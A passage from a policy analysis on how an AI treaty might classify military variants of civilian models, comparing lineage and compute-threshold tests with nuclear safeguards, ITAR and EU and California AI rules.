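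The same words would be much harder to apply in a treaty with binding duties. A company could argue that its base model left the non-military domain when it signed a defence contract, while other states could argue that a model on sale to the public never left it. An inspector cannot examine a "domain" in the way they can examine weights, an installation or a task.

### Keeping development duties and lifting use duties

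A treaty can exempt a variant from some duties but not others. Under divided treatment, development duties still apply to the base model, whoever the company's customers are, but use duties do not apply to the military deployment. That deployment is still subject to the law of armed conflict and the state's own law.

This would solve the timing problem for the base model, because nobody needs to know during pre-training who will buy a variant. It would also stop a small defence contract from exempting a large civilian run and keep foreign inspectors off the agency's network. The arrangement suits hosting-only variants especially well, because they involve no further training that could be disputed.

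EU law has precedents for lifting some duties and keeping others, though not for military AI. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a short list of provisions applies to certain high-risk systems in products such as cars and aircraft. The 2026 amendments added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit specific duties where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. A treaty could set a similar condition, lifting a duty only if the state showed that its own military procedures gave at least equal protection.

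The strongest objection to divided treatment is that fine-tuning the variant is also development, and its effects may not show up in tests of the base model. If the treaty exempts this work because the customer is military, the company can keep adding training to the variant, and nothing in the principle itself would stop it from using as much compute as the original run. If the treaty covers the fine-tuning, inspectors again need access to classified documents, which divided treatment was supposed to avoid.

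The line is harder to draw for safeguards. Retraining a model to refuse less can have almost the same effect as switching off a filter, yet only the retraining would trigger development duties. Some duties would have to apply to any loosening of safeguards, whichever method the company used.

Keeping the duty but changing who carries it out could soften the objection. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose something similar for AI-powered weapons. States would agree on testing standards, and each government would test its weapons with its own personnel, so no sensitive details would have to leave the country. A similar rule for variants would have cleared national staff test the fine-tuned model and report the results in an agreed form.

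The weakness is that each government would evaluate its own variant. Other states would have to trust its report or find a way to check it without seeing the data. Still, a report on the variant's abilities would be better than a full exemption, which would require no report, and a false report would at least breach the treaty.

Development duties would also have to apply to whoever does the training, because a treaty that imposed them only on companies would miss any fine-tuning that a government ran itself. Divided treatment gives a clear answer for the base model and for variants with unchanged weights. For a retrained variant, the drafters still need a way to decide when further training is large or significant enough to carry its own duties.

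### Keeping civilian and military development apart

The problem would largely disappear if companies built their military models separately from the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend a version of this. They want universities and companies to declare publicly how they protect the independence of civilian AI research. The institutions would also reveal any military money or ties, and promise to keep the staff, models, computers and budgets of civilian projects apart from those of military ones. Each institution would write its own declaration, because the researchers do not think one policy can suit every sector and country.

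Advocates of separating military from civilian AI projects want to protect researchers, not to classify models. They worry that defence money will bring limits on publication, hiring and foreign partnerships, and that students will end up in classified work without having chosen it. They also note that civilian objects can become lawful military targets when they make an effective contribution to military action, and that it is unclear how this rule applies to a data centre or model with both military and civilian customers. Separation would also help a treaty. An exemption could attach to a military project that shared no staff, computers or accounts with the civilian one, and inspectors could then examine the civilian project without entering the military one.

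Companies instead sell governments a version of what they have already built, because most of the cost lies in the base model. In the earlier illustrative example, a second pre-training run for the military would take about 10,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning a copy of the civilian model. The military might also get a worse model unless it could match the commercial programme's data and staff.

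Vogiatzoglou expects a milder form of separation under the AI Act. Companies that supply both public authorities and national security agencies would have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that building systems solely for national security would be profitable. The two systems could still share a base model, which would cost far less than pre-training two. The existence of Claude Gov suggests that a separate fine-tuned version can be worth the expense, at least for a customer as large as the US government.

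When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can make a military variant without asking the developer's permission. Scale AI built Defense Llama from Meta's openly available Llama model, and researchers linked to the Chinese military used an earlier Llama model for a tool called ChatBIT. Strict separation of staff and funding inside Meta would not have prevented the Chinese project.

Closed development has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since people take methods and knowledge with them when they move between projects. Besliu asked about this problem at Indra and Hensoldt, two European companies that take part in EU-funded military AI projects and also develop dual-use technology. She reported that neither had explained which internal controls keep knowledge, data and tools from passing between military and civilian work. The EU has no single institution that tracks what happens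 to such systems after the funded project ends.

Full separation could even weaken a treaty, because a government that accepted the cost would run large pre-training projects wholly inside the exemption. Drafters who wanted an easy classification might therefore encourage the secret programmes that inspectors can see least of.

A more realistic rule would let the military and commercial sides share a base model but separate the later work. The company would fine-tune the military variant with a designated team, on separately metered computers and under a separate budget, and would log any data, weights or methods that returned to the commercial side. Some of this exists already, since Anthropic says it used security-cleared staff to develop models for classified environments. Separate meters and accounts would produce figures for the added training that someone could later check, though they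 would not make the variant a separate military system.

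## The lineage test: what the variant descends from

The lineage test is a way to decide whether the military version of a model still belongs to the civilian programme when a company's military and commercial teams share a base model. Under the test, a variant belongs to the same development as its base model if its weights derive from that model's pre-training run, regardless of its name, customer or hosting.

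Pre-training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning starts from the weights of an earlier model. One set of weights derives from another if training began from that other set, or if someone calculated the new weights directly from the old ones. Quantisation, for example, rounds the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model can be the result of many such steps, which trace back to a pre-training run.

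The test is based on the pre-training run because a company does not have to build the variant from the product it sells. The company could save the weights when pre-training ends, then fine-tune one copy for the public and another for an intelligence agency. The agency's model would not descend from the public chatbot, but nearly all of its general ability would come from the same run.

### Tracing the ancestor

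An inspector would apply the test in three steps, working from the record of changes:

1. Identify the ancestor, which is the pre-training run at the start of the chain.
2. List every training step since that run.
3. Name the organisation that carried out each step and the organisation it was working for.

The first two steps establish what the variant descends from. The third helps determine who owes which duties and, under some rules, whether the model counts as new.

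The test can work even when the record has large gaps. If Claude Gov is a fine-tuned version of Claude, as Anthropic's complaint implies, it descends from Claude by definition, whichever commercial model it started from. ChatGPT Gov is an even easier case, since OpenAI apparently added no training. Both conclusions rely on the companies' own statements. Verification would have to address whether an outsider could prove descent by technical means.

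### The European rule on a model's life cycle

The nearest existing rule is paragraph 22 (23 in at least one copy) of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The Commission observes that developers build models in repeated, connected steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it reads "model" broadly. A model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. It also includes later development, before or after the model goes on sale, if the provider does the work itself or someone else does it "on behalf of the provider". The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

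According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the original provider's later work on a model is "never a new model", but another organisation that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. That threshold belongs to the compute test.

If a treaty copied this rule, a variant that the company made itself would count as the same model as its base, no matter how much training the company added, while the same training by a contractor might produce a new model. The table applies both rules to a hypothetical model that a company fine-tunes for an agency and a contractor then retrains.

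| Training step | Who trains, and for whom | Same development under the lineage test? | Same model under the EU rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The company, for itself | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for public release | The company, for itself | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on defence documents | The company, for the agency | Yes | Yes |
| Further training on one mission's reports | A contractor, for the agency | Yes | Perhaps not |

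A government variant that is legally the same model as the company's chatbot may still need new tests. The European Commission expects providers to keep a model's documentation up to date throughout its life cycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing and reducing those risks, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A treaty could name the delivery of a government variant as one of those decisions, so that the company would have to test the variant.

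The contractor's work is less well covered. If the contractor stays under the threshold, it does not become a provider, and it is hard to see how the original company could answer for training it neither did nor ordered. Small amounts of training can matter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports lawyers' observations of institutions fine-tuning openly available models with modest data sets and far less than a third of the original compute, which rapidly and materially changed the models' capabilities.

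The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their purpose is to identify which company owes which duties, so the Commission had no reason to ask whether a model was civilian or military.

### Whether it should matter who did the training

The distinction between the original developer and everyone else makes sense for allocating duties. A contractor that downloads a published model cannot document training data it has never seen. Orrick notes that a company that modifies someone else's model has duties only for the modification.

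The distinction is a poor way to decide whether a variant is a separate military system. A company and a contractor could train the same weights on the same documents with the same settings and get models that behave almost identically, yet the EU rule could classify them differently. A company that wanted its variant outside the civilian programme would only have to give the weights to a contractor, or to the agency itself, and let them run the training.

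Reports of the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data differed on who would run the training. If a treaty copied the EU rule, a variant's classification could depend on who ran the training. A company and the Pentagon might share the work, with the company's cleared engineers running the training on government computers. A contract that inspectors might never see would then determine whether the engineers were acting "on behalf of" the company or the Pentagon.

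A treaty would do better to separate descent from responsibility. It could determine descent from the weights alone, and use the names in the third step to decide who must report the added training, keep the records and admit inspectors. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built ChatBIT from one of Meta's Llama models, so ChatBIT would belong to the same development as Llama. The researchers would have these duties for what they added, but Meta would not, because it didn't know about their work.

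A model that an agency retrained entirely by itself would still descend from a civilian model, so moving the last stage of training in-house would not exempt the agency from the treaty's development duties.

### Plutonium made from safeguarded uranium

Nuclear inspectors have worked with rules of descent for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually known as INFCIRC/66, sets out how the agency checks that nuclear assistance does not "further any military purpose". Safeguards here means inspections, records and reports, not a model's refusals and filters. The rules bind a state only once it has an agreement that incorporates them.

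When uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium, a different element that no supplier delivered and that can be used in a bomb. If safeguards applied only to the uranium, a state could separate the plutonium and use it however it liked. Paragraph 19 therefore extends safeguards to material "produced in or by the use of safeguarded nuclear material". It also covers material produced, processed or used in a safeguarded reactor or other main facility, even if the material came from elsewhere.

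The agency limited how far safeguards extend by descent. Plutonium is exempt if it comes from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. Reactors below 3 megawatts of thermal power are also exempt, but the exempt reactors in one state may not exceed 6 megawatts in total, which stops a state from avoiding safeguards by building many small reactors. Safeguards also end when the agency determines that material has been used up, cannot practicably be recovered, or is too diluted for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards.

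The rule extends controls from the original material to its products, which is a useful direction for a treaty on AI. Controls on peaceful material also apply to whatever a state makes from it, and the state cannot end them by declaring the product military. If the same rule applied to models, the duties on a civilian pre-training run would also apply to a government variant built from its weights.

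Some of the nuclear limits do not carry over to models, because uranium is used up, while a company can copy a model's weights in minutes and still have the original. INFCIRC/66 lets a state remove material from safeguards if it places an equivalent amount of the same element under them. That exchange would achieve nothing with models, since the state could keep a copy of whatever it placed under safeguards. An allowance of one kilogram makes sense for plutonium, but an army allowed one copy of a model could run it on every computer it had.

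### Distilled models

Distillation is the hardest case for a test based on weights. A developer runs a large model (the teacher) on many prompts, records its answers, and trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also record the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which provides more information for training the student than the answer alone. An outsider can distil a model through its public interface, using only its text answers.

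If the student starts from random weights, none of its weights derive from the teacher's. It would then count as a new model with no ancestor under a strict lineage test, even if it had learned most of its useful skills from a commercial product. A company could use this to hide a variant's commercial origin by distilling its base model into a smaller one for the army, then truthfully declaring that the army's model shared no weights with anything on sale.

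The EU rule does not clearly prevent this. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to define, which suggests that a student and its teacher could be one model. But the Commission also starts a model's life cycle at the large pre-training run, and a student may have had its own run, which would suggest that it is a separate model.

INFCIRC/66 offers better wording. Under it, the IAEA counts plutonium as produced "by the use of" safeguarded material, even though plutonium is a different element from the uranium it came from. A treaty could likewise count a student model as a descendant if its developer used the teacher model to produce training data for it.

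That wording needs a limit, because the web now contains a lot of text written by AI models, and any model trained on web pages will learn from some of it. On a loose reading, almost every new model would descend from every popular chatbot. The treaty could count outputs only if the developer generated or obtained them for training. It could also require that they make up a minimum share of the training data, but a low share would not prove that the model that produced them contributed little, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a specific skill.

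### Merged models and models with a common ancestor

Engineers can also combine two finished models without further training. In the simplest method, they average the weights:

merged weights = *a* × (weights of model A) + (1 − *a*) × (weights of model B)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of model A goes into the mixture. This usually works only if A and B are fine-tuned versions of the same pre-trained model, because two models with separate pre-training store what they have learned in different arrangements, and averaging them tends to produce nonsense. In the usual case the merged model therefore has one ancestor, and the lineage test gives an immediate answer.

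Models with different ancestors can be combined in other ways, such as by taking some layers from each. Suppose an army pre-trains its own model in secret and adds parts of a commercial one. INFCIRC/66 has a rule for a similar mixture. If at least 30% of a reactor's fissionable isotopes (the atoms that can sustain the reaction) are in safeguarded material, safeguards apply to everything the reactor produces. Below 30%, they apply only to a matching share, so at 20% they would cover 2 of every 10 kilograms of plutonium.

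A merged model can't be divided for inspection in this way, as plutonium can, so a treaty would have to cover all of it or none. The safer rule is to cover any model with at least one covered ancestor, because the proportion of weights taken from each model is a poor guide to which abilities came with them. The army would object that borrowing a small part had opened its own programme to inspection, but it could avoid this by not borrowing that part.

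A different problem arises when a company fine-tunes one copy of a base model for an army and another for a health ministry. Both variants belong to the same development as the base, so they are in a sense related to each other. The army's exemption must not extend to the health ministry's model because of this shared origin. The company also should not be able to use one variant's test results for the other, because it may have trained them to refuse different requests. Duties that apply to the base should also apply to each variant, but an exemption for one variant should not extend to the base or its other descendants.

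### The gyro chip in Boeing's airliners

Under US arms-export law, a military classification can carry over from a part to the product that contains it. The State Department controls exports of items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under what lawyers call the see-through rule, a listed part stays controlled after someone builds it into an unlisted product, "unless specifically provided otherwise" (Code of Federal Regulations, *22 C.F.R. § 120.11*, 2022). *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* (Export Compliance Training Institute, 2025) explains that one controlled part in a commercial aircraft makes the whole aircraft subject to the arms rules.

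The QRS-11, a motion sensor about an inch across, was such a part. It weighed two ounces and cost less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). The Maverick missile used it for guidance, and in 1993 the State Department determined that the sensor had "significant military utility". Boeing's airliners carried the same sensor in their flight instruments. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 of these jets without the required licences, including 19 to China. Boeing kept exporting them after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction.

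In the autumn of 2003, President George W. Bush had to sign a waiver before two Boeing 737s containing these sensors could go to China. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004), dated 7 January, then took the sensors off the munitions list when they were an integral part of a civil aircraft's standby instruments, or when they were exported solely to be built into such instruments. The department would decide each case in writing, considering factors including whether the sensor mattered for the aircraft's safety and whether someone could remove it undamaged and put it to significant military use.

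The tracing continued after removal from the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), a Commerce Department rule of 9 February, placed instruments and aircraft containing the approved sensors under the milder civil export controls. The rule set no minimum share of American content, so it still covered a foreign-built airliner with one of these sensors in its standby instruments. In 2007 the two departments extended the arrangement to sensors in primary instruments and automatic flight controls, according to the bureau's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007).

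The change came too late to help Boeing, because the 2004 Commerce rule stated that earlier violations remained violations. Boeing settled for $15 million in a consent decree signed on 28 March 2006 and had to accept an outside compliance officer for two years. Two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, reached a $7 million settlement over the same chip, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*. The State Department alleged, among other things, that they had left material facts out of a request to classify a product containing the chip. A lineage test would be open to the same abuse, since the developer knows far more about a model's ancestry than the official classifying it.

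Critics thought the result absurd. Export Law Blog pointed out that a $2,000 part had triggered a licence requirement for aircraft worth $100 million or more. Boeing's executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get it than buying a jet and taking it apart. The rule's defenders can answer that the State Department went on to consider the danger of removal case by case. But the rule made no allowance for how little of the aircraft was military until the department wrote an exception.

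Boeing fought the military label because it brought more regulation, but an AI company might welcome the label under a treaty with a military exemption, where it would bring less. Under a see-through rule, the company could add a little defence training to its commercial model and claim that the whole model had become military. Drafters who borrow from export control should therefore keep the tracing but drop the idea that a military part makes the whole product military.

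### Military work that returns to the commercial model

A company could bring weights, data or methods from a military variant back into its public product. The lineage test works best for weights. Engineers can subtract the base model's weights from the variant's to isolate what the military training changed, then add that difference to a commercial model with the same ancestor. A skill such as reading an unusual dialect might transfer this way without any new training. The commercial model still comes from the same pre-training run, so it stays covered. The treaty should also require the company to report any military training it brings back as if it had done that training for the public product.

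Data from the military project can return to the commercial model without leaving a trace of descent in the weights. The company might reuse the project's documents, or distill the variant back into the commercial model by training it on the variant's answers. Governments have their own reasons to prevent this when the data are secret.

US arms law might also apply. Items produced from classified information are often defence articles, according to Shipping Solutions, a vendor's blog on export compliance. But JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists as open questions whether a model can itself be a defence article and whether its training data can be controlled technical data.

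An inspector could not detect returned data just by finding weapons information in the public model. Frontier models can probably already generate technical information that the arms-export rules control, as Just Security noted, and that information may have come from public sources.

Methods are the hardest to trace. An engineer who discovers a better way to train the variant will remember it on the next commercial project, and comparing weights would not reveal where the idea came from. The QRS-11 rules separated know-how from the product by moving sensors built into civil instruments to Commerce's control while leaving the technology for developing and making them with the State Department. A treaty could make a similar division by leaving the variant's secret uses alone and requiring the company to report any training method it moved from the variant into a covered model. That duty would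 depend heavily on the company's honesty.

If the treaty exempts the military training, the exemption should end for any part that comes back. The company would then have to open the development records for that part, but not for the rest of its work for the agency.

### How far descent should reach

The main advantage of the lineage test is that a company cannot change the result by relabelling a variant. The variant still descends from the same model if it gets a new name, goes to a different customer or moves to a classified network. To give it a different ancestor, the company would have to pre-train another model, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Distillation takes less compute than pre-training, so the treaty would need to count it as descent too.

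Because lineage persists, the test can also cover far too many models. A popular model with published weights can have thousands of descendants, including a hospital's note-taking program and a student's weekend project. Many are several steps removed from the original and were made by people who have never heard of the treaty. Imposing full development duties on all of them would overwhelm any inspectorate and do little for safety.

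A treaty could model its limits on the nuclear rules. It could exempt additional training below a fixed amount, and cap each organisation's exempt total so that nobody could split one large run into many small ones. It could also end the duties on a descendant that no longer had any of the abilities those duties were meant to control, much as nuclear safeguards end for material too diluted to matter. The number of steps since pre-training would be a bad substitute for this test, because a model can go through ten rounds of fine-tuning and lose very little of its ability.

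Even with those limits, the lineage test gives the same result for an afternoon of fine-tuning as for a year of military training that used more compute than the original run. A government that paid for that year of training could fairly say that most of the work on the model was its own.

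## The compute test: how much training was added

The compute test measures how many FLOP of training a variant received beyond its base model, which separates an afternoon of fine-tuning from a year of military training. A variant counts as a new model if the added compute is large, and otherwise as the same model as its base. Drafters can define "large" as a share of the base model's training compute, such as one third (a relative test), or as a fixed number of FLOP regardless of the base model's size (an absolute test).

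Let *B* be the compute that trained the base model, including any fine-tuning before its sale, and *A* the compute that someone later added to make the variant. The variant is new if:

- *A* ÷ *B* is greater than a chosen share (relative test)
- *A* is greater than a chosen number of FLOP (absolute test)

An absolute test needs only *A*, and whoever trained the variant should know it. A relative test also needs *B*, which companies often keep secret.

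Drafters also have to decide whether later training counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also later training and the compute used to run the model. A treaty that counted only pre-training would register no added training for any fine-tuned variant. Most proposed limits, such as 10²⁴ FLOP from Trager and others and 10²⁵ FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI, apply to whole models. If a base model exceeds such a limit, so do all its variants, and the limit can't be used to measure how far they differ from the base model.

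### Estimating the added compute

For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule of thumb for pre-training also works:

added FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because in many large models each token passes through only some of the weights. If a model has 1 trillion weights but uses 50 billion for any one token, counting them all would overstate the compute twentyfold. The European Commission gives the formula with the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use every weight for every token.

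Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly because the model writes many attempts at a task, and a program scores them, before the weights change. Writing an attempt takes about two FLOP per active weight for each token, even if the engineers discard the attempt. Suppose the model writes eight attempts of equal length and the engineers train it on the best one. For each token they keep, the total is 8 × 2 + 6 = 22 FLOP per active weight. A company that applied the formula only to the tokens it kept would count 6, little more than a quarter of that total.

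The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap for models with systemic risk. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, discarded attempts in reinforcement learning should count. But the developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any separate model that scores the attempts or serves as the teacher in distillation. An army's model could therefore have a low count even if its teacher took a lot of compute to train.

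A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This estimate includes discarded attempts, since the chips ran for those too. It depends on the developer honestly reporting the share achieved, which is usually lower when a model is generating output than when it is being trained.

### An invented example

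Suppose a company trained a base model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model has 200 billion active parameters. These figures and the two programmes that follow are invented. A defence contractor with access to the weights fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens of intelligence reports:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 0.005% of the base model's compute. The contractor then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to plan military operations in simulation, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20% of the base model's compute.

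To add a third of the base model's training compute by fine-tuning on documents, the contractor would need about 140 trillion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as many as it had. No defence ministry is likely to have that much useful text. For a base model of this size, reinforcement learning is the only realistic way to get near the limit, because the model generates its own training data.

An addition of 20% is large but plausible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rounded training totals of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Taken at face value, these totals imply that the further training added a third to V3's compute. The rounding is so coarse that the true share could be far smaller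 or considerably larger, so a relative test would have needed better figures to classify R1.

### The EU's one-third rule

The best-known relative test is the EU's, under which an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this threshold an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects such a change above one third but offers no test results to support that figure.

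For the invented base model, one third of the training compute is 1.67 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The contractor's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each use far less, so the variant would still count as the same model after a programme that may have cost tens of millions of dollars. The rule is designed to have this effect. A European Commission question-and-answer page says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently qualify. The Commission expects the number to grow as organisations use more compute to modify models.

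The comparison is imprecise because developers' estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. If the company reported 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 3.5 × 10²⁶, which would put the limit at 1.17 × 10²⁶. The contractor's reported 10²⁶ could be as high as 1.3 × 10²⁶. The variant would then be over the limit even though both reports were acceptable.

When the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit:

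- For a base model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The AI Act would presume that the hypothetical base model has systemic risk, because its compute is well over 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company kept the compute secret and the contractor could not estimate it, the limit would fall from 1.67 × 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifty times lower. The reinforcement-learning programme would then produce a new model, but the fine-tuning run still would not.

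This fallback makes sense in EU law because a modifier that doesn't know the figure is more likely to take on a provider's duties, which gives it a reason to ask. Under a treaty that exempted new military models, the fallback would instead give the company a reason to withhold the figure, since doing so would make its customer's variant easier to exempt.

### Three American rules

California's legislature chose an absolute test in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model.

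The contractor's reinforcement learning would easily have met both conditions. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost more than $10 million at any rental price above about 36 cents per chip-hour. The fine-tuning run would take under 7,000 chip-hours and cost perhaps $20,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

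*SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described the fine-tuning clause as mostly relevant to open-source models. Outsiders rarely have the weights of other models. But the definition did not depend on who did the training, so a company that fine-tuned its own model for a defence ministry could also have created a new covered model. A government agency that did the same training itself would have been exempt, because the bill applied only to "nongovernmental" persons and groups.

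The most useful idea in SB 1047 is its treatment of smaller changes. Unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and many fine-tuned copies were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's safety plan had to include tests of the risks they posed. A variant below the limit therefore remained subject to the duties attached to the base model. But read literally, the bill left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which produced neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The contractor's $20,000 run would have been left out too, unless the resulting model also counted as a copy combined with other software, as an agency's installation probably would.

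California's *SB 53*, enacted in 2025, has no separate threshold for added training. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the threshold, but another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make the result a frontier model.

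This cumulative count prevents a developer from staying under the line by calling part of its training "later". It does not help classify a variant whose base model had already crossed the line, as the one in the invented example had before the contractor began work. For such variants the law relies on judgement. A developer must publish a new report before it deploys a "substantially modified version", and a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Deployment under SB 53 means making the model available to a third party, so delivery to an agency could count even without a public release. The developer could then redact what national security required.

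The third American rule combined relative and absolute limits. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The controls did not cover published weights or most models derived from them. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a derived model became subject to the controls if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train a reference open-weight model, whichever was higher. The National Law Review adds that "operations" included training after pre-training.

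If the hypothetical base model had open weights and was the reference, the limit would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the contractor's programme would remain uncontrolled. Taking the higher figure kept the limit from becoming trivially low when the reference model was small. BIS never applied the test. It announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

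### A draft treaty with its own limit for later training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning any run after a model's pre-training. All further training of models that existed before the treaty would count as post-training.

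The lower limit exists because old models would remain after the ban. The researchers estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many have published weights that no treaty could recall. A treaty could still stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training. The limit is a fixed amount of compute, so a large base model gets the same allowance as a small one.

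Scher and colleagues would hold governments to the same training limits as companies. Each state would promise not to conduct training runs above the limits or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, and the training article has no exemption for armed forces. The article lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for activities the body considers safe, and gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. A defence ministry could ask for an exception, but the United States and China could each veto it.

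Even the contractor's small run would need permission, because the draft requires it for any run above 10²² FLOP. The state would have to give the technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. If the contractor worked for an American intelligence agency, a Chinese inspector could block the fine-tuning of a model on secret American reports. The draft includes access logs and a ban on removing data, but it is hard to imagine any agency accepting this arrangement.

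The draft is more flexible about routine chip monitoring, and would allow sensitive facilities to have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The researchers acknowledge that some intelligence agencies and armed forces may want no monitoring at all, but say other states would still have to verify that no dangerous training was taking place. At a secret data centre, this lighter inspection would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that foreign inspectors approve each run in person.

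The table applies the fixed limits to the invented example. Its last column assumes that the contractor runs a second reinforcement-learning programme of the same size and that the compute from both is counted as one total.

| Rule | Limit on added compute | Fine-tuning (2.4 × 10²²) | One programme (10²⁶) | Two programmes (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | 1.67 × 10²⁶ | Same model | Same model | New model |
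| EU fallback, base compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Same model | New model | New model |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ and over $10 million | Not a new model | New model | New model |
| Diffusion Rule, base open and used as the reference | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled | Controlled only if above limit: no | Controlled |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²³ for each run | Needs approval | Banned | Banned |

### What the numbers miss

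The amount of training is a poor guide to its effect, since a long run may only make a model somewhat better at mathematics. In the example, the fine-tuning on intelligence reports may matter more to an inspector than its size (0.005%) suggests, but it doesn't count under any of the limits that decide between "same" and "new".

Relative limits also grow with the base model. If the company's next model took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a contractor could add up to 1.67 × 10²⁷ under the one-third rule, more than three times the compute used to train the entire earlier model. The Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed to fine-tune on the same reports, so a fixed limit would treat developers of large models more harshly for making the same change.

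That argument works when the base model grew by adding parameters, but developers also use more compute by training a model of the same size on more data. Suppose two base models each have 200 billion active parameters, but one was trained on twice as many tokens. Fine-tuning either model on the intelligence reports takes the same amount of compute, yet the one-third rule permits twice as much added training for the one trained on more data.

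An absolute limit on added compute goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for added training, in two years 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ today, so someone would have to keep lowering the limit. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. A treaty could give its technical body the same job, though countries would argue over every change.

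Under all of these rules, crossing the limit brings more duties or a ban, so developers have a reason to stay below it. A treaty that exempted "new" military variants would create a further problem by giving developers a reason to cross the limit. A company could run cheap, pointless training until the total passed one third, and the expense might be worth it to keep inspectors away from the useful training.

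### Adding up successive runs

A developer can also stay below a limit by splitting the training into separate programmes. In the invented example, two reinforcement-learning programmes each add 20%, so the variant exceeds the one-third threshold only if they are counted together. The Commission's guidelines refer to "the modification" and give no method for adding up successive modifications.
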